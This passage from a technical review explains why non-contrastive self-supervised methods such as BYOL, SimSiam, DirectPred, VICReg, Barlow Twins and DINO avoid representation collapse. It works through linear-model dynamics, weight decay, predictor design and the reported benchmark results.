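This is a function of $F$ alone, so it has the same eigenvectors as $F$. Training keeps adding a copy of $F$ to the predictor, while weight decay and the correction for errors gradually remove what the predictor contained before.

Because $F$ does not in fact stand still, the proof tracks the difference $L = FW_p - W_pF$, which is zero exactly when the two matrices share their eigenvectors. It follows

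$$\dot L = -(LK + KL)$$
$$K = (1+\sigma^2)\Big(\frac{\alpha_p}{2}F + W_p^2\Big) - rW_p + \tfrac32\eta I$$

If every eigenvalue of $K$ stays above a fixed positive number, $L$ shrinks exponentially and the eigenvectors align. When the predictor's eigenvalues are positive, only the term $-rW_p$ can break this condition. This is most likely early in training, when the weights are small and $W_p$ is much larger than $W_p^2$.

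To check this on a real network, Tian and colleagues trained BYOL with a ResNet-18 encoder and a linear predictor on STL-10, another collection of small images. Over 100 epochs, the eigenvectors gradually aligned. The predictor also became more symmetric, though no constraint forced it to.

### A single mode

Once the eigenvectors are shared, the matrices split into separate modes, one for each eigenvector. A mode has two numbers, the predictor's eigenvalue $p$ and the representation's eigenvalue $s$:

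$$\dot p = \alpha_ps\,\big[r-(1+\sigma^2)p\big] - \eta p$$
$$\dot s = 2ps\,\big[r-(1+\sigma^2)p\big] - 2\eta s$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2p/\alpha_p$ and subtracting it from the second leaves only the weight-decay terms, and the solution is

$$s(t) = \frac{p(t)^2}{\alpha_p} + c\,e^{-2\eta t}$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the starting values. With weight decay, the last term fades and the mode approaches the parabola $s = p^2/\alpha_p$. The predictor and the encoder therefore grow or shrink together, and the predictor cannot reduce the error alone while the encoder stays useless. On the parabola, a single equation is left:

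$$\dot p = p^2\big[r-(1+\sigma^2)p\big] - \eta p$$

It has an equilibrium at $p = 0$, which is collapse, and up to two more at

$$p_\pm = \frac{r \pm \sqrt{r^2-4\eta(1+\sigma^2)}}{2(1+\sigma^2)}$$

With a target ratio of 1, an augmentation variance $\sigma^2$ of 1 and a weight decay $\eta$ of 0.04, the square root is $\sqrt{1-0.32} \approx 0.825$, so the equilibria are 0, about 0.044 and about 0.456. The table compares the two forces on the mode at several values of $p$.

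| $p$ | Push from prediction, $p^2(1-2p)$ | Weight decay, $0.04p$ | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | −0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.004 | +0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.012 | +0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.020 | −0.020 |

A mode that starts at 0.03 shrinks to zero, while one that starts at 0.1 grows and settles at 0.456. The unstable equilibrium at 0.044 separates the two outcomes. Near zero, the push from prediction is proportional to $p^2$ and weight decay is proportional to $p$, so weight decay is stronger for any small enough mode.

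If the expression under the square root is negative, zero is the only equilibrium. In this example, that happens when $\eta$ exceeds $1/8 = 0.125$, and every mode then decays to zero from any starting value. Ponce and colleagues derive the same threshold for one-dimensional inputs without assuming a symmetric predictor.

Each mode has its own starting point, so some can grow while others vanish. This is called dimensional collapse. In the STL-10 run, some eigenvalues of $F$ grew during training while others shrank towards zero.

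### Collapse remains an equilibrium

Collapse remains a solution of these equations. With weight decay it is even stable, so a small disturbance to a collapsed network dies away. It also has a lower loss than the solution that successful training reaches. In the example, with $\alpha_p = 1$ and leaving the weight-decay penalty out of the loss, the one-weight formula above gives a loss of 0.009 for the mode at $p = 0.1$ and 0.156 once the mode has settled at 0.456. Successful training has raised the loss about seventeenfold, while collapse would have lowered it to zero.

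Gradient descent with small steps cannot increase a fixed function, but training with a stop-gradient can increase its loss, because each step reduces the distance to the current target and then changes the target. Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL does not descend any loss. Ponce and colleagues prove this for a broad class of networks, showing that the updates used with a stop-gradient or an EMA target are not, in general, the gradient of any smooth function.

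If the one-weight network's updates followed the gradient of some function of $w$ and $p$, differentiating the $w$-gradient by $p$ would give the same result as differentiating the $p$-gradient by $w$. For SimSiam without weight decay, the two gradients are $pw[(1+\sigma^2)p-1]$ and $w^2[(1+\sigma^2)p-1]$. Their cross-derivatives are $w[2(1+\sigma^2)p-1]$ and $w[2(1+\sigma^2)p-2]$. These differ by $w$, so no such function exists unless the encoder has already collapsed.

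Whether training avoids collapse therefore depends on the starting weights and the settings. Ponce and colleagues simulated 10,000 small linear networks, each with randomly chosen data statistics, weight decay and starting weights. Training ended at zero in 18.0% of the runs with a stop-gradient alone and in 7.2% of the runs with an EMA target.

### Predictor speed

Collapse is less likely when the predictor learns faster. Suppose there is no weight decay, $r$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, and the predictor starts too large, with $p = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$. Both fall until $p$ reaches 0.5 or $s$ reaches zero, while $s - p^2/\alpha_p$ stays constant. With $\alpha_p = 1$ that constant is −0.51, so $s$ reaches zero when $p$ is still 0.71, and the mode collapses. With $\alpha_p = 4$, $p$ falls faster relative to $s$, and the mode settles at $p = 0.5$ with $s = 0.16$.

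But a very fast predictor removes the error before the representation can grow much. If a mode starts at $p = 0$ and $s = 0.01$, then $s$ ends at 0.26 with $\alpha_p = 1$ but at only 0.0125 with $\alpha_p = 100$. This fits the ablations, where a faster predictor helped BYOL but too many predictor updates hurt SimSiam.

In the extreme case where the predictor is always optimal, the bracket $r-(1+\sigma^2)p$ is exactly zero, and only weight decay acts on the encoder. On STL-10, Tian and colleagues set the predictor at every step to a regularised least-squares solution computed from running averages. Accuracy was 40.67%, compared with 74.51% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent.

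### Weight decay

Too much weight decay removes every mode, and smaller amounts still widen the range of starting points that lead to collapse. In the example, raising $\eta$ from 0.04 to 0.08 moves the boundary from 0.044 to 0.1. Weight decay is useful because it ties the encoder to the predictor. Without it, $p$ still settles at the right value for the amount of noise, but $s$ always depends on its starting value.

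Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, found a more useful role for it. They dropped the isotropy assumption and let the alterations disturb only some input directions. In their linear model, with a target ratio of 1, a mode can persist only if

$$\sigma^2 < \frac{1}{4\eta} - 1$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance that the alterations add in that direction. At $\eta = 0.04$ the limit is 5.25. The network discards directions that the alterations disturb more than this and can keep the others, provided they start large enough. Weight decay thus works as a filter that helps to decide which features the network learns. The two papers have two authors in common, and the later one states that the earlier explained why the representation does not vanish but not what it contains.

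The filter implies that an intermediate amount should work best. Wang and colleagues varied weight decay in ResNet-18 networks whose predictor they computed directly from the correlation matrix, and measured accuracy after 100 epochs:

| Weight decay in training | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.94% | 79.15% |
| 0.0004 | 77.83% | 84.02% |
| 0.001 | 77.65% | 83.91% |
| 0.01 | 58.12% | 65.31% |

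These values are not on the same scale as $\eta$. Multiplying $\eta$ by the learning rate gives the decay per step. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, an $\eta$ of 0.04 gives a decay of 0.0004 per step.

### The slow target network

While the encoder grows, a slow target network lags behind it, so $r$ is below 1 and the predictor moves towards a smaller value. As growth slows, $r$ rises towards 1 and that value rises too. In the example, the upper equilibrium is 0.341 at $r = 0.8$ and 0.456 at $r = 1$.

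The lower early goal helps to keep the eigenvectors aligned. For the mode at $p = 0.1$ and $s = 0.01$, with $\alpha_p = 1$, the corresponding eigenvalue of $K$ is

$$0.01 + 0.02 - 0.1r + 0.06$$

This is −0.01 at $r = 1$, so any misalignment would grow. At $r = 0.8$ it is +0.01, and the mode still grows, although more slowly. But if $r$ is too small, the mode shrinks. At $r = 0.6$ the boundary has risen to 0.1, and below about 0.57 zero is the only equilibrium. A very slow target network also makes training take longer.

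Tian and colleagues tested this account on STL-10 by comparing ordinary linear predictors with ones they forced to be symmetric, as the model assumes:

| Target network | Symmetric predictor | Ordinary predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (EMA) | 75.09% | 74.51% |
| Copy of the encoder | 36.62% | 72.85% |

The symmetric predictor failed without a slow target network, as the alignment condition implies. The condition also suggests two remedies. The first is to slow the predictor's growth relative to the encoder's. Applying weight decay to the predictor but not the encoder raised the failing result from 36.62% to 71.12%. The second is to raise the predictor's learning rate, which also made the symmetric version work. In the model, a higher learning rate helps satisfy the condition only early in training, because once a mode is on the parabola, $\alpha_ps$ equals $p^2$ and the learning rate drops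 out of the condition.

The right-hand column of the table is harder to explain. An ordinary predictor does almost as well without a slow target network as with one. The contrast between ordinary and symmetric predictors is greater on ImageNet, where SimSiam, which has no slow target network, reached 68.1% with an ordinary linear predictor and 0.1% with a symmetric one. The alignment condition explains why a symmetric predictor needs a slow target network, but the standard methods don't use symmetric predictors. Tian and colleagues leave the asymmetric case to future work.

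### DirectPred

If the predictor ends up sharing its eigenvectors with the correlation matrix, and its eigenvalues end up proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, one can calculate it instead of training it. Tian and colleagues call this method DirectPred. At each step it does the following:

1. Update a running average $\hat F$ of the correlation matrix of the predictor's inputs.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $\hat F$, as the columns of a matrix $U$, and its eigenvalues $s_j$.
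3. Set $p_j = \sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon\max_i s_i$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives weak modes a boost.
4. Use $W_p = U\,\mathrm{diag}(p_j)\,U^\top$ as the predictor, and update the encoder by gradient descent as usual.

On ImageNet, with BYOL's ResNet-50 and a slow target network, the results were:

| Predictor | 60 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained by gradient descent | 59.4% | 69.9% |
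| DirectPred | 64.4% | 72.4% |
| Two-layer, trained by gradient descent | 64.7% | 72.5% |

DirectPred, which uses a linear predictor, matched BYOL's standard predictor and beat a trained linear one. Its advantage over the trained linear predictor may partly come from the training set-up. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 100 epochs, the trained linear predictor reached 68.6% and DirectPred 68.5%. The finding that a predictor calculated from the correlation matrix works about as well as a trained one is better supported.

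The exact formula seems to matter less than the shared eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues replaced the square root with a rescaled copy of the correlation matrix plus $\epsilon I$, and called the method DirectCopy. It doesn't require computing eigenvectors, and it reached 68.8% in the same ImageNet comparison. On CIFAR-10, they raised the matrix to powers from a quarter to two, and accuracy after 300 epochs varied by less than 1.5 points.

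Changing the predictor's weak modes affects the outcome roughly as the theory predicts. Tian and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from each $s_j$ before taking the square root, which set many of the smaller $p_j$ to zero. Average accuracy on STL-10 fell to 46.57% and varied widely between runs. Alternating this rule with gradient steps brought accuracy back to 75.01%. Boosting every mode helps up to a point, but setting $\epsilon = 1$ in DirectCopy reduced accuracy on STL-10 to 31.10%. At that value, $\epsilon I$ is the identity matrix, so the predictor comes close to passing its input through unchanged, and the model always collapses when the predictor does exactly that.

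DirectPred also helps explain why two results about optimal predictors conflict less than they seem to. *The Edge of Orthogonality* argues that the predictor should be close to optimal, and the predictors it calculates on that basis beat a trained linear one, whereas Tian and colleagues' least-squares predictor did badly. Two of the four rules in *The Edge of Orthogonality* approximate the square root of the correlation matrix, as DirectPred does. A third expands the least-squares formula, but for small representations it reduces to a multiple of the correlation between online and target outputs. These rules give strong modes larger predictor eigenvalues than weak ones, while exact least squares in the isotropic model gives every mode the same value.

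### How much depends on the assumptions

Isotropy is the easiest assumption to relax. Tian and colleagues also solve the case where input directions have different variances, provided the data and the alterations share eigenvectors and training starts aligned with them. Without weight decay, the predictor's eigenvalue for each direction settles at the fraction of a view's variance that both views share. This fraction replaces $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. However, a measurement on ImageNet fits the simpler isotropic case surprisingly well, with all modes that do not vanish ending at the same value of $p$. *The Edge of Orthogonality*, which criticises the theory's strong assumptions, reports that the eigenvalues of BYOL's linear predictor, after rescaling, moved towards either 0 or 1 during training, with a growing share at 1.

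The linear model has other limitations. With no biases and data centred on zero, a linear encoder can produce a constant output only by mapping every input to zero, while a real network can produce any constant. BYOL and SimSiam also scale their outputs to unit length, which the model omits. The overall growth of $s$ therefore has no direct counterpart in their losses, which depend only on the relative sizes of the modes. The model doesn't cover the usual two-layer predictor either, apart from a suggestion that a wide hidden layer offers many starting directions, some of which happen to align quickly.

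Later theory removes some of these limits. *PEIRA* (2026) analyses nonlinear encoders, but it keeps the predictor linear and assumes it is always optimal under regularisation.

The fixed-point arguments all assume that training converges, but in large networks it may not. Ponce and colleagues trained a reduced version of V-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture for video, for 300,000 steps, once with a stop-gradient alone and once with an EMA target. In both runs, the original objective reached its lowest value early and did not return to it, and the weights were still changing at the end. Classification accuracy rose at first in both runs, then levelled off with the EMA target and declined with the stop-gradient alone.

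## Do the rival explanations of non-collapse agree?

Most of the explanations agree, at least under the simplifying assumptions they share. Several use different vocabulary but arrive at the equations of the linear model in the previous section. The exception is the earliest, Chen and He's, and experiments contradict its main claim. The others still disagree about how good the predictor should be.

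### Alternating between two sets of variables

Chen and He's hypothesis gives every image $x$ its own adjustable vector $\eta_x$, in addition to the encoder's weights $\theta$, and considers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\,\big\|f_\theta(T(x)) - \eta_x\big\|^2$$

One can reduce this loss by updating $\eta$ and $\theta$ in turn. With $\theta$ fixed, the best $\eta_x$ is the average of the encoder's outputs over all alterations of the image. With $\eta$ fixed, one then improves $\theta$. On this reading, SimSiam takes two shortcuts: it estimates the average from a single view, and it takes one gradient step on $\theta$ instead of solving for it. The stop-gradient is there because $\eta$ is held constant while $\theta$ changes, and the predictor makes up for the first shortcut by learning to predict the average. Chen and He supported this with the ablation that replaced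 the predictor with a running average of each image's representations.

They acknowledged that this does not fully explain why collapse doesn't occur. Alternation alone doesn't rule out collapse, since each half-step lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and a constant output brings the loss to zero. In the one-weight network of the previous section, the averaged target is $w$ times the unaltered input, and the best new weight is $w/(1+\sigma^2)$. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, every round halves the weight, so the encoder's output shrinks toward zero.

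Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples*, tested the averaging idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They removed the predictor, made 10 or 25 views of each image, and trained one view's representation to match the average of the others. If the predictor helps by estimating this average, computing it explicitly should help more. Both versions collapsed, with accuracy at the chance level of 1%, while Chen and He's running average reached 46.57%. The running average must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by including outputs from much older versions of the encoder, since each image's average changes only when that image comes up again.

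Their other objection is that Chen and He tested the running average on a different path from the predictor's. SimSiam's predictor is on the path that carries gradient, and the target comes straight from the encoder. Chen and He put the average on the target's path, which carries no gradient, so their test provides little evidence about the predictor. Zhang and colleagues also trained a "Mirror SimSiam", in which the encoder receives gradient only along the path without the predictor. It collapsed to 1%, compared with 66.62% for ordinary SimSiam, although they stopped the run early because its loss became undefined. Putting the predictor on both paths also led to collapse, which is to be expected because the predictor then amounts to the encoder's last layer.

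These results refute the claim that averaging the target prevents collapse. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the predictor estimates an average, because any predictor trained on squared error tends towards the average target for its input.

### Centre and residual

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative based on splitting each unit-length representation $z_a$ into a centre $o$, which is the average over the batch, and a residual $r_a$, which is whatever remains. In complete collapse, every residual is zero. Plain matching moves $z_a$ in the direction

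$$z_b - z_a = (o + r_b) - (o + r_a) = r_b - r_a$$

where $z_b$ is the other view's representation. The first term tends to enlarge the residual and the second shrinks it. Since the two views never agree perfectly, the second term is stronger and the network collapses.

In SimSiam, the guess $p_a$ moves towards $z_b$. If the predictor were on both paths, it would move towards $p_b$ instead, and the network would collapse. The difference, $z_b - p_b$, must therefore contain whatever prevents collapse. Zhang and colleagues split this difference into its own centre and residual and trained networks with one or both removed:

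| Part of the difference kept | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Centre and residual | 66.62% |
| Residual only | 66.15% |
| Centre only | 48.08% |
| Neither | 1% (collapse) |

The centre part and the residual part each prevent complete collapse, but the residual part accounts for nearly all the accuracy. The centre part contains about −0.5 times the average guess, so it pushes the outputs away from their common mean. In Mirror SimSiam the corresponding coefficient is about +0.2, which pushes them towards it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the residual part's effect to decorrelation, which makes the dimensions of the representation less redundant. They find the same two effects in contrastive learning, where subtracting many negatives subtracts the centre, and the extra weight on the most similar negatives reduces correlation.

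SimSiam's projector ends in batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch mean. The proposed explanation for why the centre still matters is that scaling each vector to unit length afterwards moves the mean away from zero again.

This account implies that a very simple predictor should be enough. Zhang and colleagues replaced SimSiam's predictor with a single bias layer, $p_a = z_a + b$, which adds the same learned vector to every representation. The network did not collapse and reached 49.82%, compared with 66.9% for the usual predictor. The learned bias had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the centre. Once $b$ has settled, $z_a$ moves in a direction proportional to

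$$r_b - m\,r_a, \qquad m = \frac{\cos(p_a, z_b)}{\|p_a\|}$$

Adding a vector that points along the centre usually makes $p_a$ longer than 1, so $m$ is less than 1 and the term that shrinks the residual is weaker than in plain matching. The one-weight network behaves similarly, because its encoder grows only when the predictor's multiplier is small enough. The bias layer works only if the encoder's output has unit length before it reaches the predictor.

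The linear model, in which an identity predictor always leads to collapse, can't describe this experiment because it has no biases and so no centre to remove. Zhang and colleagues' split covers a route to collapse that the linear model leaves out, but it is a less complete theory because it rests on conjectures about what each part of the gradient does. They tested these conjectures by training networks but did not prove them.

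### Variance and decorrelation in the linear model

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, start from DirectPred's calculated predictor. Each mode has a predictor eigenvalue $\lambda$ that rises with the variance of the representations in that direction. For a linear network trained on squared distance, with independent Gaussian inputs, the representation $\hat z$ in a mode follows

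$$\frac{d\hat z}{dt} = \lambda(1-\lambda)\,\hat z$$

apart from the learning rate. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the mode grows, and if it is above 1, the mode shrinks. Training thus regulates the variance of every mode even though the loss contains no variance term, which is why they call the effect implicit variance regularisation. The equation is the encoder's equation from Tian and colleagues' linear model with $\sigma^2$ and weight decay set to zero.

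Their analysis of cosine similarity is new, and it covers the unit-length scaling that the earlier model omitted. Under this loss, the growth of mode $m$ is roughly proportional to

$$\lambda_m\sum_{k\neq m}\lambda_k(\lambda_k-\lambda_m)$$

Suppose two modes have eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.6. The expression is $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.048$ for the weaker mode and −0.048 for the stronger one, so the first grows and the second shrinks until they are equal. Cosine similarity only makes the eigenvalues equal, without fixing their value, whereas squared distance pulls every eigenvalue towards 1.

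In both cases the factor $\lambda_m$ slows the weak modes. It arises because the gradient passes back through the predictor on its way to the encoder. Halvagal and colleagues remove it with a loss they call IsoLoss, which for squared distance is

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|z_1 - \mathrm{sg}(z_2 + z_1 - W_pz_1)\big\|^2$$

The two copies of $z_1$ cancel, so the loss has the same value as before. But the predictor is now inside the stop-gradient, and the growth rate becomes $1-\lambda$. For a mode with $\lambda = 0.1$, that raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.9. They then trained ResNet-18 encoders with the cosine version, with and without a slow target network:

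| Method | Slow target network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectPred | Yes | 92.0% | 66.6% | 88.8% |
| DirectPred | No | 12.1% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| IsoLoss | Yes | 91.5% | 69.0% | 89.0% |
| IsoLoss | No | 91.5% | 64.3% | 87.4% |

DirectPred fails without a slow target network, but IsoLoss does not. This supports the idea that, with a symmetric predictor, the slow target network is needed mainly to help weak modes grow.

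Liu, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles*, describe the stop-gradient and predictor as an implicit constraint. Let the columns of $F$ be the representations of a batch, divided by the square root of the batch size. With a linear predictor and weight decay $\eta$, they derive

$$W_p^\top W_p = FF^\top + e^{-2\eta t}C$$

where $C$ depends on the starting weights. As the last term fades, the predictor comes to match the correlations of the representations. This is the matrix version of the balance $s = p^2/\alpha_p + c\,e^{-2\eta t}$ from the previous section, with equal learning rates. It does not require the predictor to be symmetric. It does assume that each representation follows its own gradient, whereas in a shared encoder a step for one image also moves the others.

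The constraint does not make the features uncorrelated unless $W_p^\top W_p$ is also diagonal, and Liu and colleagues have only empirical evidence that it is. In a BYOL run with a linear predictor, $W_p$ became nearly diagonal, and its eigenvalues approached either one positive value or zero. When the variances are equal in every direction, the correlation matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the features are uncorrelated. Equal variances and decorrelated features are therefore the same outcome, apart from any directions that have vanished.

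Liu and colleagues then removed the stop-gradient and added the constraint to the loss. On ImageNet, with standardised features and no learned predictor, accuracy was 55.0% with a stop-gradient, 58.7% with the constraint and 50.9% with neither. The 55.0% result should be treated with caution, because without a predictor the stop-gradient should only halve the gradient. Their best version with a projector of SimSiam's size used a learned predictor and reached 67.3%, compared with 68.1% for SimSiam.

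The constraint can replace the stop-gradient, but not every other safeguard. With a learned predictor and no standardisation, the network still collapsed, because a zero representation and a zero predictor satisfy the constraint exactly. Methods that directly penalise low variance or correlated features avoid this problem.

### Two results about orthogonality

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn to predict the representation of the next state of their environment from that of the current state. Always outputting a constant would again make the prediction perfect. Their model has a finite number of states, and each state $x$ is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A matrix $\Phi$ has one row for each state and $k$ columns, so the representation of state $x$ is $\Phi^\top x$. If $y$ is the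 next state and $P$ is a linear predictor, the prediction error is

$$e = P^\top\Phi^\top x - \mathrm{sg}(\Phi^\top y)$$

Their theorem states that $\Phi^\top\Phi$, the matrix of inner products between the columns of $\Phi$, never changes during training. It requires a stop-gradient, a predictor that is optimal at every moment, and infinitely small learning steps. The proof is short. If $P$ is optimal for squared error, the error has no remaining linear relationship with the predictor's input, so $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top x\,e^\top] = 0$. The stop-gradient update is

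$$\dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}[x\,e^\top]\,P^\top$$

Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ on the left gives $\Phi^\top\dot\Phi = 0$. The rate of change of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is this product plus its transpose, so it is also zero.

The columns can therefore rotate together, but their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. If every state had the same representation, all the columns would be parallel, so a representation that starts with two or more independent columns cannot collapse completely, nor can it lose a dimension.

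Tang and colleagues checked this on 100 randomly generated environments with two columns that started at right angles. The columns stayed nearly perpendicular with both safeguards, but began to align when gradient could flow into the target or noise disturbed the optimal predictor. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves a related result for linear models. In its experiments, the similarity between columns was several orders of magnitude smaller with a stop-gradient or EMA target than without one.

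Fixed angles alone don't make a representation useful, so Tang and colleagues also ask where the columns rotate to. The rotation never reduces the information that the representation captures about which states follow which, provided that three conditions hold: the columns start orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), the states are equally likely as starting points, and the transition probability matrix is symmetric. Even then, the rotation can stop at a poor solution. If the matrix is not symmetric, the rotation can temporarily reduce this information.

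*The Edge of Orthogonality*, which shares three authors with that paper, applies a related idea to BYOL. It shows that the optimal linear predictor is close to an orthogonal projection, a matrix that leaves some directions unchanged and removes the rest. If the two views of each image have nearly the same representation, the best predictor copies the first view's representation in every direction that the data occupy and can output zero in the others. The eigenvalues of Liu and colleagues' trained predictor followed a similar pattern.

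*The Edge of Orthogonality* interprets the stop-gradient and moving average as an efficient way to make the representation orthonormal. Tang and colleagues prove a weaker claim, that training preserves the representation's initial angles and lengths.

### Where the predictions conflict

Tang and colleagues' theorem agrees with the linear model, in which an always-optimal predictor leaves only weight decay acting on the encoder. But Halvagal and colleagues' equalisation needs a suboptimal predictor. If alterations add no noise, the best multiplier is 1 for every mode, which makes $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ zero. A weak mode grows only because DirectPred gives it a multiplier below the optimum.

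Comparing an optimal predictor with a trained one can help separate the two accounts, and two of the earlier ablations made this comparison. Tian and colleagues and Grill and colleagues both used least-squares predictors. Their networks avoided complete collapse but learned less than with the standard method, as expected if an optimal predictor preserves the representation's initial variety without adding to it. Neither experiment meets the theorem's conditions, since both used deep networks and finite learning steps. Tang and colleagues themselves report partial collapse when the steps are finite.

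The accounts also disagree about removing the predictor while keeping the stop-gradient. Halvagal and colleagues predict that nothing changes under squared distance and that the modes slowly become equal under cosine similarity. Tian and colleagues' model implies that the encoder shrinks at a rate set by the variance of the alterations. Halvagal and colleagues' simulation agreed with their own prediction, but its alterations had a variance of only 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), so any shrinkage would have been slow and easy to miss. When Chen and He removed the predictor from SimSiam, which uses cosine similarity and much stronger alterations, accuracy fell to chance. Halvagal and colleagues' averaged equations probably fail to predict this because they leave out the noise from the alterations. Training networks without a predictor at several strengths of alteration would test this explanation.

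The loss affects how well the shared equations describe the standard methods. Halvagal and colleagues tracked the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix in ResNet-18 encoders. With squared distance, the eigenvalues settled near 1 for DirectPred and IsoLoss, as predicted, but remained spread over a wide range with BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. With cosine similarity, which BYOL normally uses, the eigenvalues followed the predictions closely and rose one after another. Liu and colleagues found that the correlation matrices of BYOL and SimSiam moved closer to the identity during training on ImageNet, even with two-layer predictors that their theorem does not cover.

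## Can a term in the loss rule collapse out directly?

A term in the loss can give a constant output a high loss, so that training avoids it without a stop-gradient, predictor or slow target network. Dimensional collapse is harder to prevent this way, because the term has to measure the spread of the embeddings from a single batch, and no measure captures every aspect of that spread.

### VICReg

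VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation), which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun proposed in 2021, adds two penalties to the plain matching loss. For a batch of $n$ images with embeddings $z_i$ and $z'_i$ in $d$ dimensions, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\|z_i-z'_i\|^2 + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j}\max\Big(0,\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^{j})+\epsilon}\Big), \qquad c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk}^2$$

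Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are the two sets of embeddings, $z^j$ is one coordinate across the batch, $C$ is the covariance matrix, and $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are weights. The first part, the invariance term, is the matching loss. The variance term penalises a coordinate only when its standard deviation falls below 1. The covariance term penalises pairs of coordinates that vary together. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the gradient finite.

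Take four images in two dimensions, and suppose the two views of each image always get the same embedding, so the invariance term is zero. The penalties for one set of embeddings, leaving out $\epsilon$, are:

| Embeddings | Variance term | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|
| Four at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Two at (1, 1), two at (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.78 |
| One at each corner (±1, ±1) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 0 and incur the full variance penalty. In the second, each coordinate has a variance of 4/3, which satisfies the variance term, but the covariance is also 4/3, so the covariance term adds a penalty of 1.78, the square of 4/3. Only the square arrangement of points incurs neither penalty.

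The table also shows the effect of removing each term. Without the variance term, a constant encoder again has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and the covariance term further favors shrinking the outputs. Without the covariance term, the line in the second row has zero loss. Without the invariance term, the encoder can scatter the views evenly, regardless of which image they came from.

The CIFAR-10 experiment by Hua and colleagues is in effect an ablation of the two penalties, although it used normalisation layers instead of loss terms. Accuracy rose when they fixed the variance and rose again when they removed the correlations. They also found that loosening the variance constraint even slightly can defeat it. When they let the network learn a scale for each normalised output, accuracy fell from 70.85% to 10.00%, which is chance. When they added 0.1 to the variance before dividing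 by its square root, accuracy fell to 34.47%. With that change, a channel with variance $\sigma^2$ comes out with variance $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+0.1)$, so the network can still shrink the normalisation layer's output by shrinking the layer's input.

### Why the stop-gradient becomes unnecessary

In BYOL and SimSiam, the stop-gradient keeps the encoder from lowering the loss by making its targets easier to predict. In VICReg, a target that hardly varies raises the loss, so gradient can flow through both views. Unlike in the stop-gradient methods, VICReg's update is then the ordinary gradient of a fixed function. With small enough steps, training therefore cannot go from a low loss to the higher loss of a constant output.

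It matters that the penalty uses the standard deviation and not the variance. Suppose one coordinate has standard deviation $s$, and rescaling it leaves the two views disagreeing by the same proportion, so the matching loss is $\rho s^2$. With equal weights and $s$ below 1, the loss is

$$\rho s^2 + (1-s)$$

Its slope is $2\rho s - 1$, which is negative whenever $s$ is small, so a nearly collapsed coordinate always grows. If the views disagree badly, with $\rho = 1.5$, the coordinate settles at $s = 1/3$. A penalty of $1-s^2$ would give a slope of $2s(\rho-1)$, and the same coordinate would shrink to zero. In the linear model of BYOL, near zero, weight decay is stronger than the push from prediction. Here the push does not weaken as $s$ shrinks, while weight decay on a single linear layer does.

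The variance term competes with the matching loss, so the spread it actually produces depends on the weights and the data, as the coordinate that settles at 1/3 shows.

### Barlow Twins

Barlow Twins, which Jure Zbontar and colleagues proposed in the same year, combines matching and variation in a single matrix. The method centres each coordinate over the batch and computes the correlation $\mathcal C_{jk}$ between coordinate $j$ of the first view and coordinate $k$ of the second. The loss is

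$$\mathcal L = \sum_j (1-\mathcal C_{jj})^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq k}\mathcal C_{jk}^2$$

The first sum is small when each coordinate agrees across views, and the second is small when different coordinates are uncorrelated. The loss is zero when $\mathcal C$ is the identity matrix, as it is for the four corners of the square. For the two pairs on a line, every entry is 1, so the first sum is zero and the second adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. A constant encoder's outputs do not vary, so with a small constant in the denominator their correlations are 0 and the first sum is 2.

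Correlation does not depend on scale, so shrinking the embeddings does not lower the Barlow Twins loss. In the opening four-input example, where the two views differed only in the scale of one coordinate, the good encoder has a loss of exactly zero.

Neither method needs negatives in the contrastive sense, but both compare images within a batch when they compute variances and correlations, so neither could work on one image at a time.

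### DINO's constraints on the target

DINO, which Mathilde Caron, Hugo Touvron and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the stop-gradient and the slow target network but has no predictor. It changes how the target network produces its targets. Both networks output $K$ scores for each view, and a softmax turns the scores into $K$ shares that sum to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target distribution $t$ and the online network's distribution $q$, which splits into two parts:

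$$H(t,q) = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q)$$

The second part measures how much the networks' output distributions differ. It is zero whenever they match, even if the networks produce the same distribution for every image.

Two operations change the target scores before the softmax. Centring subtracts a running average of the scores over many images. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number called the temperature, which increases the differences between them.

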